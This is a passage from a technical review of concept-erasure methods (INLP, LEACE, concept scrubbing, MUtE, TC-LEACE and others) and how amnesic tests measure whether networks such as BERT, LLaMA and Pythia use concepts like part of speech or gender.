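INLP did less harm than its random control when it removed the dependency relation or the fine part of speech. Under Elazar and colleagues' rule, neither result is evidence that BERT uses the property. The result for the fine part of speech contradicts the original study, where INLP removed 585 directions and did far more harm than its control. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in INLP's training, which affect how many rounds it needs.

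The control was also flawed in these two cases. Removing 779 random directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves nothing, and removing 765 leaves three dimensions. INLP's directions overlapped more, so removing them left more dimensions. The researchers roughly estimated that the activations varied in 739 dimensions before INLP, and afterwards in 110 for the dependency relation and 122 for the fine part of speech. The control therefore removed more than INLP did, although both used the same number of directions. A better control would remove as many dimensions as INLP did.

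Mean projection did more harm than LEACE on every property, although probes did about equally badly after either edit. Since both methods guard the concept, the extra loss probably comes from damage to other information. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it takes less compute, and adding LEACE if the controls indicate a problem. But here mean projection passed its controls and still raised the estimated loss for coarse part of speech from 4 to 7 points.

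After LEACE, probes for the dependency relation and the fine part of speech scored 14.3% and 16.3%, about 3 points above the majority guess. These scores are higher than the theory would suggest, but such a small excess is within the limits of LEACE's guarantee.

The results with masked words were similar. LEACE lowered accuracy from 56.98% to between 37.60% and 50.44%, while its random controls stayed above 56.5%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues ran each reported experiment once, after finding similar results in test runs. Lowering accuracy more than random erasure does is also an easy standard to meet, since *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that deleting a few random directions consistently had no effect on its models.

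### What restoring the label shows

LEACE appears to do better than INLP when the correct labels are added back. On unmasked BERT, adding them after LEACE raised word accuracy to between 96.58% and 96.83% for the three properties. After INLP, it rose to 87.06% for the dependency relation, 92.23% for the fine part of speech and 96.56% for the coarse one.

But the LEACE figures are higher than BERT's original 94.12%, so the test did more than restore what the eraser had removed. It also retrained the part of the model that turns activations into words. Elazar and colleagues measured the effect of this by adding labels to activations they had not erased and retraining in the same way, which raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points. A full recovery should therefore reach about 97% to 98%. By that standard, their own result for the fine part of speech (92.7%) is about 5 points short, even though it is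 close to the original accuracy.

When the word is masked, the labels also provide new information. BERT has to infer the hidden word's part of speech from context, and a probe recovers the coarse category only 84% of the time, while the added label is always right. In the masked experiments of Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, accuracy after LEACE and restoration was 64% to 67%, up from the original 57%. Some of that gain must come from information that the original activation didn't contain.

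The gain from restoration is also hard to interpret. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues had to change the output part of the model to make room for the labels, and the changed model reached an accuracy of only 0.11% to 1.17% on the LEACE-erased activations before retraining. The rise of about 96 points after retraining combines the effect of the labels with the effect of repairing the output. Retraining on the erased activations without labels, or with shuffled labels, could separate the two effects, but neither study reports doing this.

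A failed restoration is more informative than a successful one. If the model can't recover even with the correct label and retraining, the eraser must have destroyed something else the model needed, as INLP did with the dependency relation. A successful restoration shows that the erased activation still contains enough other information to identify the word, but it doesn't show that the original model used the label, because an edit that removed nothing would give the same result.

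### Which layer matters most

The experiments above erased a property after the last layer. An experimenter can also test where the model depends on the property most by erasing it at one layer at a time and letting the rest of the network run.

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information, using 18 tags, from unmasked BERT. INLP, which removed 360 dimensions, did the most harm at layer 6. LEACE, which removed 17, changed accuracy and loss only mildly until layer 8 and caused the largest drop at layer 11. The choice of eraser therefore shifted the apparent location of the concept's use by five of BERT's 12 layers.

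The random control in this experiment deleted 18 dimensions, which suits LEACE but is far too small for INLP. Elazar and colleagues had also used INLP to erase the coarse part of speech layer by layer, but their random control deleted the same number of directions as INLP each time. They found the largest loss at layer 11, 41 points beyond the control. The two studies used different sets of tags, but their agreement suggests that the peak at layer 6 reflects the size of the INLP edit more than the role of part of speech.

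Later layers can rebuild a concept that the experimenter removed, so even a well-controlled profile doesn't simply show where the network uses it. When Elazar and colleagues erased the coarse part of speech at any of the first seven layers of unmasked BERT, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy, compared with 17 to 46 points when they erased it further on. Early erasure may therefore do little harm because enough layers remain to rebuild the concept, which may also explain part of the rise towards layer 11.

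Masking the word changed the profile again, and the coarse part of speech then mattered most around layer 3 and at layer 12. After an erasure at layer 2, probes at later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy, compared with 32% for always guessing the most common class. Anyone claiming that BERT uses part of speech "at layer 11" therefore has to specify whether the word was masked, as well as the eraser and the control.

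### Erasing at every layer

In concept scrubbing, Belrose and colleagues erase the concept at every layer to keep the network from rebuilding it. They report that INLP is unsuitable for this because the combined damage from several layers turns a transformer's output into gibberish. LEACE removes few enough dimensions to make scrubbing possible.

Erasers fitted separately to each layer of the unedited model can fail when used together. Each edit changes the activations that reach later layers, so the later erasers no longer fit them.

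For example, let the concept $s$ and some other information $u$ each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. Suppose the first layer's activation is $(s, u, su)$, where $su$ is their product. The next layer copies the first entry and multiplies the other two, which gives $(s, s)$ because $u \times su = s$.

The LEACE eraser fitted on the second layer of the unedited model subtracts the average of the two entries from both, turning $(s, s)$ into $(0, 0)$. LEACE at the first layer removes only the first entry, since neither $u$ nor $su$ is correlated with $s$. The first activation becomes $(0, u, su)$, and the second layer produces $(0, s)$ instead of $(s, s)$. This second-layer eraser then subtracts the average, $s/2$, from both entries, leaving $(-s/2,\; s/2)$, from which a linear probe can read $s$ perfectly.

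Concept scrubbing avoids this by working through the layers in order:

1. Fit LEACE to the activations at the first layer.
2. Erase the concept from those activations.
3. Run the next layer on the erased activations, and fit a new eraser to what that layer produces.
4. Repeat until the last layer.

In the example, the second eraser would then be fitted to $(0, s)$ and would turn it into $(0, 0)$. Fitting the erasers in order takes extra storage or time. Belrose and colleagues saved the activations of every example between layers, which took up to 500 gigabytes. Recomputing them instead makes the computing time grow with the square of the number of layers.

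Real networks do rebuild concepts in this way. In *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024) scrubbed the speaker's gender from two speech recognisers, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, and trained probes on the input and output of each layer. The probes failed on the erased inputs, but they recovered gender almost completely from the early layers' outputs. Only the last two layers didn't restore it at all. Scrubbing erases the concept after each layer, but it doesn't stop a layer from reconstructing it internally.

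### Language models without parts of speech

Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part of speech from language models in the LLaMA and Pythia families. They used about 4 million tokens to fit the erasers and another 4 million to test the models. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. For comparison, they scrubbed with spectral attribute removal, which usually needs a larger edit to remove the concept. As a control, they deleted a random subspace of the same size at every layer, using a new one for each batch of text.

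The performance measure is bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The last column gives the result for predictions based only on each token's overall frequency.

| Model | Unedited | Random control | LEACE | Spectral removal | Token frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
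| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

For LLaMA 7B, an increase from 0.69 to 1.73 means that the typical probability the model gives each correct byte falls from about 62% to 30%. Random erasure had no measurable effect on this model. Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They attribute the larger losses from spectral removal to unintended damage to other information, and note that using that method alone would have overestimated the importance of part of speech.

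The same could be true of some of the LEACE results. After LEACE scrubbing, Pythia 160M, 6.9B and 12B predict text worse than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A predictor that lacked only part of speech could still use those frequencies, so the missing information can't by itself explain a worse score. The models were never trained on scrubbed activations and seem to malfunction when they receive them, so their scores don't measure how much they ordinarily gain from part of speech. The LLaMA models and Pythia 1.4B still predict better than the frequency baseline, so this objection doesn't apply to them, although malfunction may also contribute to their losses.

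The speech recognisers give a different result. On TIMIT, a collection of recorded sentences in American English, scrubbing gender raised Wav2Vec2's word error rate only from 23.96% to 24.18%. On audiobook recordings from Librispeech, it rose from 2.76% to 2.77%. Gender is easy to decode from Wav2Vec2, but the model hardly needs linearly encoded gender information to transcribe speech.

Krishnan and colleagues describe the effect on HuBERT as slight too, but its error rate rose from 19.23% to 21.57% on TIMIT and from 2.07% to 2.90% on Librispeech, which is 40% more errors. They report no random control, so it isn't clear whether HuBERT uses gender or is more sensitive to being edited at every layer.

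### A control based on another task

Scrubbing is useful for concepts that are difficult to patch. In *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, Kumon and Yanaka (2025) studied whether small transformers use syntax to handle sentence structures they haven't seen in training. Pairs of sentences that differ only in their syntax are hard to construct, and scrubbing doesn't require them.

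Kumon and Yanaka trained models to translate English into Japanese or to convert it into logical formulas. In training, phrases such as "on the table" modified only direct objects, as in "The child broke a cup on the table". The test included sentences such as "The friend gave the girl in the room a hat", where the phrase modifies the indirect object. The full translation model got 47% of these right. By switching off selected weights, they found a subnetwork that got 91% right.

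Erasing all information about where phrases begin and end cut this subnetwork's accuracy to almost zero, while erasing only the information about phrases attached to indirect objects reduced it less. Kumon and Yanaka infer that the subnetwork partly relies on a shortcut that doesn't use the relevant syntax. It may instead recover the missing structure from the phrase information that the narrower erasure left in place.

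One control for concept removal measures damage to a particular ability, which deleting random directions can't do. It tests whether the model can still translate individual content words, a task that shouldn't need syntax. A linear classifier read the translations from the model's activations. In the full model, its accuracy was 90.1% before any removal, 88.8% after removing phrase boundaries and 90.0% after removing dependency relations. In a subnetwork for another sentence type, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy from 88.0% to 81.2%.

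The check that the erasure worked is less convincing. After scrubbing, a linear probe labelled every word correctly in 0% of sentences for almost all the removed concepts. But even a probe that labels 80% of words correctly, with independent errors, would get every word right in only about 11% of ten-word sentences. A probe can therefore score near zero on whole sentences and still label many individual words correctly.

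## Concept information that survives LEACE

Suppose an activation is a single number, +1 or −1 for positive reviews and +3 or −3 for negative ones, with both signs equally common in each class. Both classes have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes neither the activation nor the network's behavior. But the number's absolute value still identifies the class, and later layers could use it.

Two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, are enough to read this code. If one receives $x - 2$ and the other $-x - 2$, their outputs add up to 0 when $x = \pm 1$ and to 1 when $x = \pm 3$.

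In this case, a linear probe would fail even before the erasure, which would warn the experimenter. The experimenter gets no such warning if the network encodes the concept twice. Suppose the activation has a second entry, which is +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones. A linear probe now succeeds before LEACE and fails after it, because LEACE removes the second entry and leaves the first. If the later layers read only the first entry, behaviour doesn't change, and the amnesic test wrongly suggests that the network doesn't use sentiment.

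### How much nonlinear probes recover

Most of the concept can survive LEACE in real data. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) applied LEACE to three sets of text representations, then trained multilayer perceptrons to recover the concept. The first set contains GloVe word vectors, and the second contains BERT's final activations for Bias in Bios, a large collection of short biographies. The third, DIAL, contains activations for tweets in African-American or Standard American English, with dialect as a proxy for race. The table gives the perceptrons' average accuracy over five runs, in percent.

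| Concept | Chance | Before LEACE | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender of words (male, female) | 50.0 | 100.0 | 96.3 |
| Gender of words (male, female, neutral) | 33.3 | 100.0 | 81.1 |
| Gender in biographies | 53.5 | 99.4 | 98.6 |
| Race in tweets | 50.0 | 88.0 | 84.5 |

The words' gender labels came from their positions along a single direction, so even a concept that is linear by definition can leave nonlinear traces after LEACE. In the biographies, LEACE made gender somewhat harder to learn, raising the description length, a measure of the effort a probe needs, from 2.7 to 15.7 kilobits. The nonlinear erasers in the same study raised it to over 190 kilobits.

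These results don't show that a network uses the surviving information. The probes were trained to find it using up to 256,000 labelled examples, whereas a network's later layers have fixed weights. The experiment also has no later layers to test, because the representations come from the end of an encoder or, for GloVe, from a fixed table of word vectors.

One result from Saillenfest and Lemberger comes closer to showing that a network uses the remaining concept information. They trained a nonlinear classifier to predict the sentiment of the tweets and measured how much its predictions differed between the two dialects. LEACE reduced this gap only from 0.26 to 0.17, while one nonlinear eraser reduced it to 0.04. A classifier trained for another task therefore seems to use some of the dialect information that LEACE leaves behind. But unlike the layers of an existing network, this classifier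 was trained on the erased activations.

*LEACE* suggests that linear erasure may be enough in ordinary networks if they represent concepts as directions. Belrose and colleagues are less confident about networks trained with concept scrubbing, because these might learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. A direct test would erase a concept with both LEACE and a nonlinear eraser at the same site, and check whether the nonlinear eraser changes behaviour more than a control edit of the same size. The studies of nonlinear erasers discussed below mostly train new classifiers instead.

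### What a softmax can pass on

The concept can reappear even if only a linear map and a softmax follow the erasure. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) consider a log-linear classifier, which computes linear scores and turns them into probabilities with softmax. The classifier is trained for another task, such as predicting a profession, after a linear eraser has removed gender. They ask whether its answers can reveal gender.

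The information that activations carry about a concept, relative to a family of predictors, is the cross-entropy of the best constant guess minus the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in the family can reach from the activations. Activations guard the concept against the family if this difference is below a small threshold. If the predictors are unrestricted, no computation on the activations can add information about the concept, by the data-processing inequality. If the family is restricted, a computation can increase the measured information by converting information that the predictors couldn't use into a form that they can.

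Ravfogel and colleagues prove that when the concept and the classifier's answer are both binary, the answer can't leak the concept. A linear classifier applied to another's yes/no output is itself a linear classifier of the original activation, so it can't recover anything new. The proof covers a simplified family of classifiers that output only two probabilities, $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$.

This simplification matters in the earlier example, where a few extreme values hid the sentiment from linear predictors. The answers of a binary classifier with its boundary at 0 would still reveal the sentiment in 90% of cases.

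With more than two classes, the leak can be complete even in the simplest layouts. Suppose activations lie equally often at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the concept is present at the first and third points. The mean is (0, 0) with or without the concept. A four-class classifier whose weight vectors are these four points multiplied by 3 gives the point (1, 1) the scores 6, 0, −6 and 0, which softmax turns into a probability of 99.5% for the first class. Each of the other points likewise gets its own class, so adding the probabilities of the first and third classes reveals whether the concept is present.

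A linear predictor could not recover the concept from the four scores alone, because they are linear functions of the activation. In this example, the first and third scores always add up to zero. The leak comes from the softmax. Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any number of regions and show that the leak can be arbitrarily close to complete.

The classes in this construction are chosen to fit the layout of the data, so it doesn't show that classifiers trained for ordinary tasks leak this much. But it refutes the argument that a language model's output layer, being linear, can't recover an erased concept. Ravfogel and colleagues find this argument in earlier work, including *Amnesic Probing*. The output layer chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, so it has far more boundaries than the four-class example. Erasing a concept after the last layer therefore doesn't guarantee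 that the model's predictions are independent of it.

### Estimation error and new prompts

LEACE makes the class means equal on the activations used to fit it. A linear probe trained on those activations is therefore guaranteed to fail, which doesn't show that a probe would fail on other data. Ravfogel and colleagues distinguish this empirical guardedness from guardedness on the underlying distribution and leave the precise relation between the two to future work.

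A rough calculation shows how much of the concept can return on new data from the same source. Take two equally common classes with normally distributed activations of $d$ entries and the same spread, and fit LEACE on $n$ independent examples. In units of the variance within a class, the estimated difference of means has an error variance of $4/n$ in every direction. LEACE removes the estimated difference. If the true difference is much larger than the error, the part of it that remains has an expected squared length of about $4(d-1)/n$. The accuracy of the best linear classifier on new data is then about

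$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For activations with 768 entries, this is 81% if $n$ is 1,000, 61% if it is 10,000 and 53% if it is 100,000. A probe would need plenty of new data to reach these figures. Neighbouring tokens in a text are also not independent, so 100,000 tokens are worth fewer than 100,000 examples.

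More data from the same source doesn't help if the concept lies along another direction in a new prompt format. In the worked example for LEACE, the eraser measures an activation along $(1, -1)$ and subtracts the result along $(1, 0)$. Suppose the class means in the new format differ by $(0.8, 0.6)$ instead of a multiple of $(1, 0)$. The eraser subtracts $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$ from the first entry, which leaves a difference of $(0.6, 0.6)$. The edit reduces the length of the difference only from 1 to 0.85, so most of the linear signal survives.

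An experimenter should therefore fit the eraser on one set of data, train the probe on a second and test the probe on a third. The probe's data should include every prompt format that the behavioural test uses. Otherwise, unchanged behaviour may simply mean that the eraser didn't work on the test prompts.

### Erasers for nonlinear predictors

To stop every possible predictor, an eraser must give the classes the same distribution, not just the same mean. Kernel methods approach this by mapping each activation to a longer list of nonlinear features and erasing linearly in that space. In the opening example, the feature $x^2$ is 1 for positive reviews and 9 for negative ones, so a linear eraser can find the difference. The kernel is a formula for the inner product of two mapped activations, so the method can use very many features without computing each one.

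*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that kernelized erasure works reasonably well if the predictor uses the same kernel as the eraser. Multilayer perceptrons and predictors with other kernels could still recover gender. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti explain that such an eraser guards only against linear predictors in its own feature space.

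For example, suppose $x$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability in one class, while in the other it is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise +2 or −2 with equal probability. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a mean square of 1, so an eraser that uses the features $x$ and $x^2$ changes nothing. Yet $|x|$ still distinguishes the classes, because it is always 1 in the first and never 1 in the second.

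Akbari and colleagues therefore train an encoder, Obliviator, to make its output statistically independent of the concept. They measure dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between nonlinear functions of the output and functions of the label. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the output and the label are independent. The output must also stay dependent on the original activation, and on task labels if available. These aims conflict and the problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator makes a sequence of small changes.

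#### Density matching

LEOPARD, the method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learns an orthogonal projection after which the classes have similar distributions. It compares them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD),

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar{k}_{11} + \bar{k}_{22} - 2\,\bar{k}_{12}.$$

Here $\bar{k}_{11}$ and $\bar{k}_{22}$ are the average similarities of two activations from the same class, and $\bar{k}_{12}$ is the average similarity of two from different classes. Similarity is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. For the Gaussian kernel that LEOPARD uses, the true MMD is zero only if the distributions are the same. Training reduces an estimate of the MMD, so it doesn't guarantee independence.

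LEOPARD works poorly on strong linear signals and better after a version of LEACE has removed them. On the biographies, gender could still be predicted with 82.1% accuracy after LEOPARD alone reduced the activations from 768 dimensions to 150. Removing the linear signals first lowered this to 55.9%, close to chance. But accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell from 80.0% to 65.5%, and keeping only 50 dimensions reduced it to 54.1%. An amnesic test with this eraser would delete 618 dimensions, so it would have the same problem as a test with INLP.

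#### Matching each class to a shared distribution

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) gives each class its own invertible map to a shared distribution. In the opening example, the map for negative reviews could divide activations by 3, and the map for positive reviews could leave them unchanged. Every activation would then be +1 or −1, so its size would no longer reveal the class, but its sign would be preserved. Applying the positive map to +1 and then reversing the negative map gives +3. This is a counterfactual activation, which has the other value of the concept but the same erased version.

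MUtE builds these maps in rounds:

1. Rotate all activations in the same way.
2. For each coordinate, find the activation's rank within its class and substitute the value at that rank in a standard normal distribution.
3. Repeat until a probe on validation data does no better than the majority guess, which took 70 rounds for the biographies.

MUtE has to predict a new activation's class to choose which map to apply. Complete erasure is guaranteed only if this prediction is always right, and Saillenfest shows that errors prevent exact convergence. Probes recovered gender from the biographies with 53.2% accuracy and race from the tweets with 50.2%, which is about chance. Profession accuracy fell to 70.2%. Some of this loss may be unavoidable because gender and profession are correlated.

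Saillenfest also turned counterfactual activations of short biographies back into text. About 85% of the gendered words had the intended gender, compared with 65% for the better of two linear methods. But in one biography, the college's location also changed from Pennsylvania to South Carolina. Saillenfest then compared the texts with versions in which rules had changed only the gendered words. BLEU, a measure of word overlap, was 33, compared with about 60 for the linear methods and 79 when the decoder received the activations of the rule-based texts. Decoding errors therefore explain only part of the difference, and the map seems to change more than gender.

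#### Reconstruction with the label supplied

The newest method, from October 2026, trains an encoder and a decoder together. In Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, the encoder turns an activation $X$ into an erased version $Z$, and the decoder has to reconstruct $X$ from $Z$ and the concept label $C$. The training loss is

$$\text{squared reconstruction error} + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(Z, C).$$

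The decoder receives the label separately, so $Z$ doesn't need to contain it. In the opening example, $Z$ could be just the sign, and the decoder would multiply it by 1 or 3 depending on the label. The first term penalises the loss of any information other than the concept, and the second penalises any trace of the concept in $Z$.

Simai and colleagues prove that if reconstruction is perfect and $Z$ is independent of $C$, no other version of $X$ that is independent of $C$ retains more information about $X$ than theirs. The proof assumes that a one-to-one function generates each activation from the concept and other information independent of it. They state that training on a finite sample isn't guaranteed to reach this ideal outcome.

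The table gives each method's results, in percent, on BERT's activations for the biographies. Chance is 53.5% for gender, and always guessing the most common profession gives 33.5%. Simai and colleagues supplied the figures for Obliviator and their own method, and the others come from Saillenfest's two studies, so small differences may come from the probes rather than the methods.

| Eraser | Gender, nonlinear probe | Profession |
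|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 80.0 |
| LEACE | 98.6 | 79.8 |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| MUtE | 53.2 | 70.2 |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56 | about 74 |

The best nonlinear method loses about 6 points of profession accuracy, while LEACE loses almost none. A low gender score is also evidence only about the probe that produced it. Saillenfest and Lemberger's probes did little better than chance after two older nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, were applied, but Akbari and colleagues report that a suitable classifier can still partly recover concepts after such methods.

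#### Returning the result to the network

Most of these erasers are hard to use for amnesic patching. A network's later layers were trained on activations in their original coordinates, but MUtE and the two encoders produce vectors in new ones. LEOPARD's projection avoids this problem but removes many dimensions.

An experimenter could instead use MUtE's counterfactual map or Simai and colleagues' decoder to give every activation the same concept value. If $Z$ is independent of the concept, anything the decoder computes from $Z$ and one fixed label is also independent of the concept. Simai and colleagues used their decoder in a running model, although they used it to steer the final activations of the language model Qwen2.5-7B from toxic to non-toxic. This lowered the toxicity of its text from 0.163 to 0.074. They added only the difference between the decoder's outputs for the two labels,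 because reconstruction errors can accumulate when the whole activation is replaced at every token.

### Whether complete erasure is feasible

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that preventing every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept is intractable without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arise. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, an activation could contain the concept in encrypted form, which no feasible computation could decode without the key. If a known algorithm generated the data, one could instead remove the link between the concept and the activation where it arises.

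Later work supports the condition in this conjecture more than it challenges the conjecture. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much information an eraser can keep while removing a concept completely, and gives a function that guarantees this removal. But the function works only if the activations take finitely many values, and it requires their distribution, which may be hard to estimate from few samples. MUtE requires a perfect predictor of the concept, and Simai and colleagues' guarantee depends on assumptions about how the activations arise.

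The near-chance probe results don't refute the conjecture either, because probes would also fail on an encrypted concept. But amnesic patching only has to keep the concept from the later layers of one particular network, and information those layers can't decode can't affect how the network uses the concept.

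## Correlated concepts and collateral damage

LEACE can also remove more than the concept. If the concept and the network's task are correlated in the fitting data, the edit removes part of the task signal, so performance can fall even if the network never used the concept. The edit may also disrupt later layers by giving them values they rarely receive. Random-subspace controls often fail to detect either problem.

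### How erasure removes part of the task

Suppose a network sorts biographies into surgeons and nurses. The activation at some site is $(t, s)$, where $t$ is 1 for surgeons and −1 for nurses, and $s$ is 1 for men and −1 for women. The professions are equally common, 90% of the surgeons are men, and 90% of the nurses are women. The later layers read only $t$, so the network doesn't use gender.

The mean activation is $(0.8, 1)$ for men and $(-0.8, -1)$ for women. LEACE removes this difference and returns $(t - 0.8s,\; 0)$. The first entry falls from 1 to 0.2 for male surgeons and rises to 1.8 for female surgeons.

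Suppose the later layers add an unrelated amount, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and answer "surgeon" if the total is positive. Before the edit, the network is always right. After it, the network is right for only 70% of male surgeons and female nurses, who make up 90% of the data, and its overall accuracy is 73%. An experimenter would wrongly conclude that the network uses gender. The random-subspace control wouldn't correct this mistake, because in an activation with hundreds of entries, a random direction contains almost none of $t$. The edit also makes the output depend on gender, although it didn't before the edit.

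In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) split the covariance $c$ between activation and concept into two parts:

$$c = \underbrace{(1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1}_{\text{within task classes}} + \underbrace{q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(\nu_1 - \nu_0)}_{\text{through the task}}.$$

Here $q$ is the share of examples in task class 1. Within task class $k$ (0 or 1), $c_k$ is the covariance between activation and concept, $\rho_k$ is the share of examples with the concept, and $\nu_k$ is the mean activation. The part through the task grows with the association between the two labels and the distance between the task classes. In the example, it accounts for the whole first entry of $c$.

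An experimenter can make this part zero by fitting LEACE to data in which the concept is equally common in both task classes. In the example, the edit then returns $(t, 0)$, and the network keeps its accuracy. A probe could still predict gender from profession in the original data, but that doesn't matter for testing whether the network uses gender itself. Balancing requires enough examples of the rare combinations, here female surgeons and male nurses.

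### Earlier evidence from INLP

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, found a related problem in INLP. They proved that a probe may use task features even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns probes trained to maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest examples.

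For example, let the first entry of an activation carry the information for the task and the second carry the concept. Examples with the concept lie at $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 3)$, and those without it at $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$. The second entry alone separates them with a margin of 1, but giving both entries equal weight raises the margin to 1.41. INLP therefore deletes the direction $(1, 1)$, which turns both $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ into $(0, 0)$. A network that uses only the first entry can no longer distinguish these two examples.

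To test this on trained models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the concept, so the concept could not help them do the task. They then applied INLP, fitted to data in which the concept and the task were correlated to different degrees. One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "no" and "never". INLP did not reduce the classifier to guessing when there was no correlation, but it eventually did at every nonzero correlation tested. In those cases, someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

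Stopping INLP early doesn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task where the two labels agreed in 80% of examples, Kumar and colleagues examined the classifier when its accuracy began to drop. Changing the concept in the input shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25%, more than before the erasure. They conjecture that every probe-based method will fail in similar ways. LEACE trains no probe and makes only one edit, so it can't remove more of the activation with each round, but the covariance it relies on also mixes concept and task.

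### The conflict between two kinds of guardedness

A better eraser can't fully avoid this problem. He and colleagues distinguish guardedness over the whole dataset, which requires men and women to have the same mean activation, from guardedness within each task class, which requires this separately among surgeons and among nurses. They prove that if binary task and concept labels are associated, both kinds can hold only if the two task classes also have the same mean activation.

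The proof is short. Take a linear score whose average is $g_1$ for surgeons and $g_0$ for nurses, with no difference between men and women in the same profession. If a share $\pi$ of a group are surgeons, the group's average score is $g_0 + \pi(g_1 - g_0)$. The averages for men and women therefore differ by

$$\beta\,(g_1 - g_0),$$

where $\beta$ is the share of surgeons among men minus their share among women, or 0.8 in the example. Guardedness over the whole dataset requires this difference to be zero. Since $\beta$ isn't zero, $g_1$ must equal $g_0$, so the score doesn't separate the professions on average.

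LEACE must therefore either remove the linear task signal or leave linear information about gender within at least one profession. In the example, it leaves gender information. Male surgeons score 0.2 and female surgeons 1.8, so anyone who knows the profession can determine gender exactly from the score.

The same conflict arises with nonlinear erasers. If the erased activation is completely independent of the concept but still contains information about the task, someone who knows the task label must be able to learn something about the concept from the activation. This can happen even if the two labels are unrelated. Suppose each label is a fair coin toss and the activation records only whether they agree. The activation alone then contains no information about the concept, but together with the task label it determines the concept exactly.

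The damage to a linear task score depends on $\beta$. Suppose surgeons score $D$ higher than nurses of the same gender, for both men and women. If erasure only shifts men's scores relative to women's, the gap between male surgeons and female nurses shrinks to $(1-\beta)D$, while the gap between female surgeons and male nurses grows to $(1+\beta)D$. In the example, $D$ is 2 and the gaps are 0.4 and 3.6. The gap shrinks for the typical pairs, which are also more numerous.

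### Two erasers that use the task label

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes the covariances within the task classes, $c_0$ and $c_1$, and leaves the part due to the task. It applies the LEACE formula to both covariances at once, so it makes the smallest affine edit that achieves linear guardedness within each class. It requires both labels for fitting but neither for editing new activations, and it removes at most two dimensions.

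*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLINCE, a method that keeps guardedness over the whole dataset and also preserves the exact covariance between activation and task label. Among the linear edits that meet both conditions, it uses the one with the smallest mean squared change. The table shows the three methods applied to the biographies.

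| Person | Share | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | 45% | (1, 1) | (0.2, 0) | (0.56, 0.44) | (1, 0.8) |
| Female surgeon | 5% | (1, −1) | (1.8, 0) | (5, 4) | (1, 0.8) |
| Male nurse | 5% | (−1, 1) | (−1.8, 0) | (−5, −4) | (−1, −0.8) |
| Female nurse | 45% | (−1, −1) | (−0.2, 0) | (−0.56, −0.44) | (−1, −0.8) |
| Mean squared change | | 0 | 1.64 | 4.56 | 0.36 |

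The first entry averages 1 for surgeons in the original data and 0.36 after LEACE. SPLINCE restores this average to 1, but half of the increase comes from the few female surgeons, whose first entry it raises to 5. TC-LEACE leaves the first entry unchanged and replaces the second with the best guess of gender from profession.

An amnesic test with TC-LEACE measures whether the network uses gender beyond what profession implies. A network that uses the second entry would still receive nearly the right value for male surgeons and female nurses, so its behaviour might hardly change on typical data. The effect would appear for female surgeons and male nurses, where the second entry changes sign, so the test data must contain enough of these cases.

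### Tests on chest radiographs and faces

He and colleagues tested the erasers on 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. A hospital might share such images as activations instead of pictures. The task was to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), and the concept was the presence of a chest tube, which indicates earlier treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so $\beta$ is about 0.77.

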